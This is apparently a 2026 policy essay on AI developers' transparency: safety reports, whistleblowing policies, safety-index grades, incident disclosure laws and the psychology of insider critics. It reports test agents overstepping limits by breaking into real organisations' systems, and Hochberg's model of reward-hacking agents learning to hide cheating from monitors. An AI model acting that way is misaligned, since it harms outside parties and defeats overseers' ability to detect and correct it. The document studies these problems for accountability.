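Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and summarises what outside testers found. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter noted that the safety results came with the release this time, but complained that Google still hadn't named the testers.

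Bad publicity may have made Google more punctual, but the law also changed between the releases of the two models. The AI Act's duties began in August, and California passed SB 53, which requires transparency reports. Google met the request that these laws also supported, but not the request to name its testers, which depended more on public pressure.

Other companies have found similar ways around their promises. Nolan reported that OpenAI said it wouldn't publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That is a defensible reading of the 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than existing ones. But a company can decide when its promise applies if it decides which models count as "frontier" or "experimental".

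### Campaigning for whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy explains how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. In July 2025 the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) began a campaign for six developers to publish their policies. Only OpenAI had already published its policy, in October 2024.

OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy is one of the better examples of bad publicity working. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, it followed the row over the company's exit terms and July 2024 reports that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before contacting regulators. The other five companies hadn't had the same scandal, and none had published a policy.

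Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, five months after the campaign began. The published part covers only breaches of the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls Anthropic the first of these companies to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal.

That claim is doubtful, because SB 53, which includes whistleblowing rules, was about to take effect. In the same month, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It had also signed the EU code, which lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) points out.

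But Google and xAI had accepted the same part of the EU code and faced the same campaign, and they published nothing, so neither the code nor the campaign can explain on its own why Anthropic acted. Anthropic had publicly endorsed SB 53, so it may have been more willing to act.

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations, and in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) it judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

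The contents of OpenAI's policy suggest that both the law and the campaign could have mattered. The policy cites California's law but doesn't promise the monthly updates that the law requires for people who report a problem. It promises to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, which addresses one of AIWI's criticisms. If OpenAI had been responding only to the law, it would probably have added the monthly updates before the retaliation checks. Rivalry may also have helped, since OpenAI's revision came a month after Anthropic's policy. According to The Information, the revision could in turn put pressure on other developers.

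By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine major developers with a published policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In about a year of campaigning, one more company had published its policy, and only in part. Transformer reported that one developer, which AIWI wouldn't name, had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Google's parent company didn't answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

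A company with a good whistleblowing policy can still treat whistleblowers badly. The Index's reviewers found that several companies' records didn't match their policies. The reviewers were especially critical of Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

### What happened to the companies' grades?

The AI Safety Index offers the longest comparison over time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published four editions since 2024. For the latest edition, seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Their evidence, which ran up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies.

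The table shows three of the four editions. The 2024 grades come from a magazine article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
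| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The leading companies' Index grades rose between 2024 and 2025, and they may have risen because companies wanted to avoid embarrassment. But in the same period, the Seoul signers reached their deadline for publishing frameworks and the EU code arrived, and both would have improved grades even without the Index. Between December 2025 and July 2026, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose.

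Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have done so even with its old grade of D, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Its higher grade could reflect real progress, since the reviewers credited it with more evaluations and a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

Meta had also started to cooperate with its graders. It wasn't among the five companies that answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), but it answered the next one. For the first time, xAI did not. Both companies had received a D in December, so the same grade was followed by opposite reactions.

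xAI's fall to an F is just as hard to interpret. The reviewers found large gaps in its testing, but they had less information from the company than before. The Index had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had mass-produced sexual images of children.

The clearest evidence against the power of ratings is that the highest-ranked companies retreated from their commitments. The reviewers found, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still came first overall and had the best grade for its framework.

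A company can abandon an important promise and see little change in its overall grade, especially if it improves elsewhere. The overall grade is the average of six area grades, so a fall from B to C in one area lowers it by only a sixth of a point, about half the difference between a C+ and a C.

### Better grades without better safety

The Index gives companies credit for some things that are much easier than testing a model, such as answering the institute's own survey and signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Four companies without a safety framework got slightly higher marks in that area for signing such commitments. One reviewer objected that these commitments were generic.

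Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A developer could test its models carefully and still disagree with the proposal, so this indicator measures opinion as well as conduct.

A company that wants a better grade will start with whatever is cheapest. Suppose a whistleblowing policy costs $50,000 to write, a month of extra testing costs $5 million, and each would raise the company's grade by the same amount. The company would write the policy first and might never pay for the testing. Outsiders would see the same improvement in the grade either way.

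Graders can't easily correct for this because they seldom have access to companies' internal information. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Wang and colleagues used only what companies chose to publish, and Stelling and colleagues graded companies' promises. Many of the graders' strongest criticisms of conduct draw on lawsuits and press reports, which gives companies another reason to keep incidents quiet.

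Companies can also refuse to answer the survey. A company that already expects an F loses little by refusing, so the graders may get the least information about the developers they are most worried about.

Wang and colleagues suggest asking companies for better evidence when they make a promise. Each company could publish a report six months later on what it had done to keep the promise and whether it had changed anything because of it. If the six companies that signed the White House accord did this, their reports would be due at the end of March 2027. Outsiders could then check the reports against what the companies' new auditors found, if the companies let the auditors publish their findings.

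## What makes a developer report its own incidents?

Developers have agreed to test their models much more readily than to report what goes wrong. A good test result helps sell a model, and even a bad one can make the company look careful. An incident report is closer to an admission of fault, and California has already used OpenAI's own publications against it in court.

An incident will also often stay secret if the developer doesn't report it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

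Near misses are even harder to discover from outside, because they leave no victim to complain. They are probably also much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI is similar, a developer that reports only actual harm leaves out most of the incidents others could learn from.

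Other developers get most of the benefit from an incident report. Once Anthropic had found the fault in the testing environment, it could fix its own tests without telling anyone. Its report was most useful to competitors that might have been testing models in the same environment.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026?

In each case below, a model in testing or training did something on other people's systems that nobody had authorised.

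| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three Anthropic cases | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agents target outsiders in a UK government test | 25–28 July | 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Meta's model breaks into a company | Unclear | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
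| A fourth Anthropic case | January | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google's model breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| Anthropic's agents submit visa applications | Unclear | 9 October | Anthropic, then the *New York Times* |

OpenAI came forward quickly, but had little choice. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it and had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Over the weekend of 18–19 July, OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own agents were responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI (2026) published its statement two or three days later. By then Hugging Face had logged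 more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, so investigators might well have traced them to OpenAI anyway.

The details came out more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no release date, while AI executives demanded more information. Hugging Face published a 23-page account on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day. OpenAI later published its technical report, and it cooperated with an outside investigation.

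Outsiders revealed some of what OpenAI's agents had done earlier. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), reported that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public software repository, in May. According to Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), agents had also taken over a German wiki and were using it as a message board, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks when the press revealed it. OpenAI may not have known about all of these incidents, but it seems to have waited to disclose the wiki takeover.

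Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found its first three cases by the next day, told the testing company and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July, although nobody outside had exposed the incidents. The fourth case took longer because the first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and disclosed the case about eight months after it happened. Preparing for an outside investigation can therefore uncover incidents before the investigators have read anything.

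Meta confirmed its incident only after The Information had reported it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to 5 August. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking when it had detected the activity, whether it had told any federal agency, and why it hadn't disclosed any earlier incidents. Meta's "disclosure" is therefore weaker evidence of openness than the word suggests.

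Google waited longest after finding out. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) attributes the story to the *Wall Street Journal*. Google had known since July, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (Willison, 2026), so it stayed silent for at least seven weeks. It said the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also reported that the model retrieved no information. But Google had another reason to keep quiet. After Meta's confirmation, the analyst Patrick Moorhead had told Osmonbekov that such incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and would cause developers problems with customers.

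Anthropic disclosed the visa case only in part. On 9 October it described its agents' activity without naming the websites. The *New York Times* then learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it doesn't sell models. In its tests, which used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, some agents targeted real people and organisations. The attempts failed and, as far as the Institute knew, did no harm, so this was a near miss. The Institute still published a detailed technical paper a week after the tests ended.

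### Did one disclosure prompt the next?

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own, and the dates support this, since Anthropic began searching two days later. Without that disclosure, it might not have looked for these incidents until months later. Anthropic also had something to gain by publishing when it did, because a company looks better if its incidents seem milder than a rival's. It pointed out that it had found its incidents itself, and that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

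The earlier disclosures probably also made it easier for Meta to admit its incident. Its spokesperson said that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", which the first company to admit an incident couldn't have said. But Meta's admission still came after a press report.

Google's case is the best evidence against the idea that one developer's disclosure leads others to disclose. Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and Google had already learned of its own incidents or was about to. Yet even after three rivals disclosed their incidents, Google said nothing about its own until a newspaper contacted it.

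The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google also had a common cause. All three companies had used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, whose environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving Irregular on 5 August. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. If Irregular then checked its work for other clients, those developers could have learned of the fault from Irregular, even without reading another developer's report. More people would also have known about the fault, making a leak more likely.

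Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a private channel for warning one another. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying new abilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. Anthropic says it began its search after OpenAI's public statement, so the private channel doesn't seem to have alerted it any sooner.

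One company's report can lead another to look for incidents, but publishing them is a separate decision. OpenAI, Meta and Google each spoke publicly after someone outside the company had found something. Anthropic deserves some credit for speaking before any outsider had, although one company in one summer is a small sample.

### What the law requires

A reporting duty is supposed to remove a company's choice about whether to report an incident. The deadlines below for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come from the laws as enacted.

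| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Two to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
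| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |

The EU's updates address a real problem, which is that a developer's first account of an incident can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew that explanation after concluding that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly. A company that has to get everything right in its first report will want to wait, so Wei and Heim suggest letting developers file a short report soon after a severe incident and amend it later.

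The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) explains that the American laws apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control. Under SB 53 as enacted, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. This helps explain why California said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet its threshold. A company could comply with the law without reporting any of the incidents in the table above to the state.

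Companies will use such gaps. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told US regulators their defects weren't safety-related, including one that later issued a recall for the same defects. Some states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Google may sincerely believe that its incidents did no harm, but if a rule lets each developer judge what is harmful, many will sincerely believe the same about their own incidents.

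Nobody outside government can easily count how many reports developers have filed. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither American law requires public disclosure, and that the EU has no mandate to pool its reports or share them publicly. From 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, which could give the first official figure. Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks, more than three times the EU code's longest deadline, but this doesn't show that it broke the code. Reports are confidential, so Google could have told the AI Office in time without the public knowing.

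A count would also be easy to misread. If reports rise from 10 to 20 in a year in which AI use triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third, unless companies have also become less willing to report. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating harm and use separately, and drawing no conclusion when the data are too poor.

The companies didn't seem well prepared for these duties. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. All but Meta had already accepted the EU code's safety chapter.

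The US government has relied on a warning instead. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that after the visa case, President Trump's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But participants in the meeting that followed discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want to comply still need to know whether reporting an incident after three days counts as a delay. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems.

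### How aviation gets people to report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to describe mistakes and near misses, which they might otherwise keep to themselves for fear of losing their licences.

A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude, for example, can report it to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and so can't punish anyone. NASA removes the details that would identify the pilot. It then looks for hazards that recur across reports, alerts the people who can fix them, and publishes lessons for everyone else.

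The pilot also gets limited immunity. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't normally use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it usually waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. A pilot who is unsure whether anyone noticed a mistake therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

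Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, to see which designs might suit general-purpose AI. They describe aviation's system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting and credit its success partly to NASA's neutrality, legal protection, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early. But they doubt the system would transfer easily to AI.

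The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a neutral party receive the reports is evidently not enough to get companies to take part if they see no benefit.

AI developers also have reason to stay out because they compete harder than airlines do over the technical details that a useful report would contain. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Many people outside the developers see AI's failures first, since the same model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a school, so a system for developers' staff alone would miss many failures.

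Another difference is that aviation's immunity mostly protects individuals, while the main debate about AI is about protecting companies. An AI engineer who reports a near miss fears being fired or sued by their employer, and a government promise not to fine the employer wouldn't help with that. An AI reporting scheme would need to protect engineers from retaliation by their employers, in addition to shielding companies from government penalties.

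### When penalties teach concealment

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, argues that punishing AI models for misbehaviour during training can produce more hidden misbehaviour. The argument is not about fines on companies. When a developer catches a model cheating on a task, it can change the training to withhold reward for cheating that a monitor detects. The model may then learn to stop cheating or to avoid the monitor.

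In Hochberg's mathematical model, solving a task earns a reward of 1. An AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that the task is impossible. Cheating costs it *k*, and hiding the cheating costs a further *c*. If the monitor catches open cheating with probability *D* and hidden cheating with probability *d*, then under the penalty

open cheating pays 1 − *D* − *k*

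hidden cheating pays 1 − *d* − *c* − *k*

Hiding is better for the agent whenever the penalty it avoids, *D* − *d*, is greater than the effort of hiding, *c*.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, with *k* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.1 (these numbers are invented). The agent's expected net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.55 for hidden cheating. If honest work reduces the reward by 0.3, its net reward is 0.7 on a task the agent knows it can solve, so the penalty works as the developer intended. On an impossible task, the net reward for honest work is 0, so the agent hides its cheating. The developer could prevent this only by catching more than 85% of hidden cheating. An agent that isn't sure whether it can solve a task will start hiding its cheating once it puts the chance that the task is impossible above about 21%.

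The developer may think the problem has gone away. In one of Hochberg's simulations, the share of attempts that the training monitor flagged fell about tenfold after the penalty. The share flagged by a second monitor, which was not used in training, settled at six times that level.

Impossible tasks are common enough for this to matter. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

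Hochberg's first remedy is to fix the test so that cheating earns no reward, even when undetected. The second is to reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, this reward would have to exceed 0.55, and the developer would need to check some of the reports to keep the agent from giving up on tasks it could solve.

The order of the reward and the penalty also matters. When the simulations introduced both together, honest reports had not replaced hidden cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with a basic training method, and in all of the runs with Adam, a widely used method. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs. A likely reason is that reporting a solvable task as impossible is false and earns little reward, so training on solvable tasks makes the network less likely to report at all.

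The evidence from real models is weaker. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs and looked for models that passed the visible coding tests but failed many more of the hidden ones. Large gaps between the two appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty. A large gap doesn't prove cheating, but this result doesn't support the idea that penalties usually make things worse, and Hochberg agrees that it doesn't show that penalties increased concealment. The argument is best read as a warning about when a fall in detected cheating can mislead.

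### Should companies that report get immunity?

Similar arithmetic applies to companies, though Hochberg doesn't model them. Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost $200 million, so silence costs $20 million on average. If a government doubled both costs, the advantage of silence would grow from $30 million to $60 million.

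Reporting an incident would become cheaper than hiding it if the chance of exposure rose above 25%, or if companies faced a cost of more than $500 million only for incidents they had hidden. In 2026 journalists and independent researchers probably did more than any regulator to raise the chance of exposure. Reporting would also become the cheaper choice if government protections for companies that report brought the cost below $20 million. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

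Critics can reply that immunity weakens accountability. A developer that lets its agents break into another company shouldn't escape the consequences just by reporting it, and the other company may want compensation. Penalties can also make firms more careful. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies wanted to avoid having breaches to report.

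Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the two goals require opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. For AI, a mandatory system could cover serious harm and leave developers open to penalties and lawsuits, while a confidential system could protect reports of near misses. Aviation's limits on immunity make roughly the same distinction. The Hugging Face hack would clearly belong in the first system and the UK government's failed attacks in the second.

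Google's incidents are harder to classify. If entering a company's systems without taking anything counts as a near miss, Google would have had a safe way to report in July, but the three companies might never have learned that its model had been inside. The confidential system would therefore need to require developers to tell anyone whose systems their models entered. Immunity should cover only the report itself, so that victims can still use any other evidence of carelessness they find.

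Applied to companies, Hochberg's sequence would mean opening a protected reporting channel before threatening anyone for reporting late. The US task force made its threat while its reporting system was still only planned. It also chose a builder very unlike NASA. Michael is a senior official at the Pentagon, which buys AI from several developers and has already punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. A developer deciding whether to report a failure to him would have to consider what else the Pentagon might do with the report.

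## Are AI researchers more easily persuaded by one of their own?

The Pentagon official assigned to build a system for AI developers to report their failures comes from outside the AI community. Engineers might be more willing to report if a respected AI researcher asked them to, and a campaigner for safety testing might have more success by having such a researcher make the case.

Psychologists have good evidence that people resent criticism of their group less when it comes from a member. They have weaker evidence that a member's criticism is better at changing minds or behaviour. The few studies of AI researchers can't settle the question, because the arguments in them differed in content as well as in author.

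### Why people mind criticism from outsiders

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) gave Australians a script in which a speaker, identified as Australian or foreign, made negative or positive comments about Australia. Readers tolerated criticism surprisingly well from an Australian but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. The same pattern appeared when the group was university students instead of a nation.

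Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. *Rules of engagement* points out that people were equally open to praise from insiders and outsiders, so the effect isn't simply a dislike of outsiders.

Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, found that outsiders' experience with a group made no difference to how their criticism was received. Foreigners who had lived in Australia for years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never visited, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004). This suggests that outsiders don't get a worse hearing simply because they know less about the group.

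Perceived motive explained the difference much better. Readers thought that Australian critics were trying to be constructive and that foreign ones weren't, and these judgements statistically accounted for the friendlier response to Australians. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned readers to speakers but couldn't assign their opinions about motives. Someone who already dislikes a comment may then assume that the speaker meant harm.

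Hornsey and Imani also found that a lack of experience can hurt an insider. People therefore seem to expect a fellow member to be knowledgeable but give an outsider little credit for knowledge.

If this carries over to AI, a policy expert who spends five years learning how models work may still sound like an outsider to the people who build them. But the comparison with nationality may be too pessimistic, because learning about Australia doesn't make anyone Australian, while learning to do AI research is more or less how people become AI researchers. A policy expert who published good technical work might eventually count as one.

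A better argument doesn't seem to help an outsider either. *Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013) varied both the quality of the argument and the critic's group. Quality affected how people responded to insiders but not to outsiders, which the paper calls a "somewhat depressing conclusion" for outsiders who want to reform a group. The result also means that an insider can't rely on membership alone, because readers notice when a fellow member argues badly.

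### How big is the difference?

Psychologists often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers usually vary. *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) reports that the gap between insiders and outsiders has typically been 0.63 to 1.0 standard deviations on questionnaires. One earlier study of behaviour found a gap of only 0.27.

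We can compare a random person who read an insider's criticism with one who read the same criticism from an outsider. If the source made no difference, the first would respond more favourably 50% of the time. The usual questionnaire results correspond to a figure between 67% and 76%, assuming answers follow a bell curve. For behaviour, the figure is about 58%.

The early questionnaire results may also overstate the effect. Most of the classic studies had too few participants to measure it reliably, according to *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021). Small published studies tend to exaggerate effects because journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small study usually needs a large result to reach significance.

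But the effect has survived stricter tests. It appeared in two registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers know the results, and in an experiment with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. In that experiment, Thürmer and McCrea had participants read four critical comments about their own or another nation. After each comment, participants could deny the commenter tickets for a prize draw, but doing so left them with fewer tickets too, because they received half as many as they gave. People in all three countries rejected outsiders' criticism of their own nation more than identical criticism from a fellow citizen.

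The comments in that experiment were harsh insults. One called a nation's people "dim-witted" and another said they would cheat at every opportunity. A request to spend 20 days testing a model isn't an insult, so an AI researcher might care much less about who is asking.

The kind of criticism also seems to matter. Rösler (2021) found that people were less defensive about criticism of their group's competence than of its morality, even when the criticism came from outsiders. An outsider might therefore persuade a developer more easily by saying that its test missed a danger than by calling the company reckless.

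Researchers have also had trouble explaining the effect. In a 2021 experiment, Thürmer and McCrea found that it was larger among bystanders who belonged to neither group than among members of the group under attack. They had expected the opposite, which is what should happen if people are mainly defending their own group. *Rules of engagement* similarly found that people penalised members of their own group for criticising another one. Many people seem to believe that groups should do their own criticising. This belief may not be universal, because bystanders in the later experiment showed the effect in Canada and Japan but not in China.

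If the rule applies to AI, outside campaigners who attack AI researchers could lose sympathy among people with no connection to the field.

### Resenting a critic while agreeing with the criticism

A person can dislike a critic and still accept the criticism. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, reports experiments that help separate these reactions. In the first, University of Wyoming students read a comment saying that students there lacked culture and diversity. Some were told that a fellow student had written it, and others that a student at a rival university in Colorado had. All the students then had five minutes to divide between replying to the comment and solving anagrams.

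Students who thought the critic came from Colorado spent 43% longer on their replies than those who thought the critic came from Wyoming, and they solved fewer anagrams (3.7 on average, compared with 5.2). They were also more likely to attack the critic (21% did, compared with 3%). But the two groups disagreed with the comment to about the same extent.

The table compares this experiment with the next two. In the third, each solved anagram earned a ticket for a prize draw, so a long reply could reduce the student's chance of winning.

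| Participants | Insider and outsider | Average time spent replying to each | Agreement with the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 Wyoming students | Wyoming student; Colorado student | 90 seconds; 129 seconds | No clear difference |
| 153 students in Konstanz, Germany | European; American | 116 seconds; 138 seconds | Lower for the outsider |
| 123 Wyoming students, with a prize draw | Wyoming student; Colorado student | 115 seconds; 123 seconds (no clear difference) | No clear difference |

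The critic's identity clearly affected agreement in only one of the three experiments. In that experiment, the students in Konstanz rated the American's motives 1.38 standard deviations worse than the European's, but their agreement with the criticism differed by only 0.41 standard deviations, less than a third as much.

I think this is the most important result for anyone choosing a messenger. The main benefit of an insider may be a calmer conversation, and engineers may still disagree with the criticism. A calmer conversation is useful anyway, because engineers who spend a meeting arguing with the critic aren't using that time to fix the test.

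Outsiders can also reduce the hostility. In two further experiments, Thürmer and colleagues found that the extra arguing disappeared when people first had a chance to affirm their group's good qualities. Praise from the critic may work similarly. In an experiment with 827 American students on criticism of racial groups, critics of another race got a better reception if they praised the group first. Admitting faults in their own group didn't help, although it had in earlier research on nationality.

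### What climate messengers achieved

Climate change is a useful comparison because many American conservatives distrust the people who usually talk about it. In a study published in 2021, researchers led by Matthew Goldberg ran online advertisements for a month in two congressional districts, showing Republicans videos about climate change from people whose views were likely to resonate with conservatives. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful rose by several percentage points.

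That is a good result for a month of advertising, and it comes from outside the laboratory. But the campaign didn't show the same videos with liberal speakers to a similar group of Republicans, so some of the change might have come from hearing the facts, whoever presented them.

Experiments that do vary who gives the criticism have had mixed results. In one, meat eaters became more interested in learning about sustainable behaviour after criticism from a fellow meat eater than after the same criticism from a vegan. But Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton found that outsiders were better than insiders at getting people to say they would act in more environmentally friendly ways, especially when the outsiders blamed the group's values. They attributed this to outside criticism making people worry about their group's image. The experiment with 827 students tested for a similar advantage and found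 no significant difference in willingness to change.

These findings are compatible if insiders change people's behavior by convincing them that the criticism is right, while outsiders may embarrass them into acting. AI developers have sometimes published more about their testing after press criticism that they presumably resented, so an unpopular critic can evidently still be useful. However, all three experiments measured interest or intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will.

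### When membership stops helping

Groups tolerate criticism from members partly because they assume that members are loyal. Once they doubt a member's loyalty, they can judge that member more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. The review *Why being right is not enough* suggests that people ask three questions about a critic: why the person said it, whether it was appropriate to say it then and there, and what response would serve them best. People usually trust an insider's motives, but they may still think the criticism was made at the wrong time or place, or that rejecting it would serve them better.

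Tan (2016), in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, reviews experiments in which insiders lost some or all of their advantage. This happened when they:

- seemed to have little attachment to the group
- had only recently joined it
- criticised it in front of a public audience
- spoke while the group was in conflict with another one

An AI researcher who criticises the industry could easily meet all four conditions. Staff often change companies, so many critics are fairly new to theirs. At a company trying to release models quickly, concern about safety can itself look like a lack of commitment. Resigning and giving up shares may convince the public that a critic is sincere, but former colleagues could see the resignation as a sign that the critic has left the group.

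*Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought insiders chose a less appropriate audience when they criticised the group to outsiders. Other staff should therefore look more favourably on a researcher who complains at a staff meeting than on one who makes the same complaint in a magazine, although managers can ignore the staff meeting more easily.

In *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, Adelman and Dasgupta (2018) found in three experiments that critics from inside a group lost their advantage over outside critics when people felt that their group was under threat. In autumn 2026, AI developers faced lawsuits, public hostility and calls for their staff to resign. If employees see these as threats to people like them, insiders may have the least advantage when the public most wants them to speak up.

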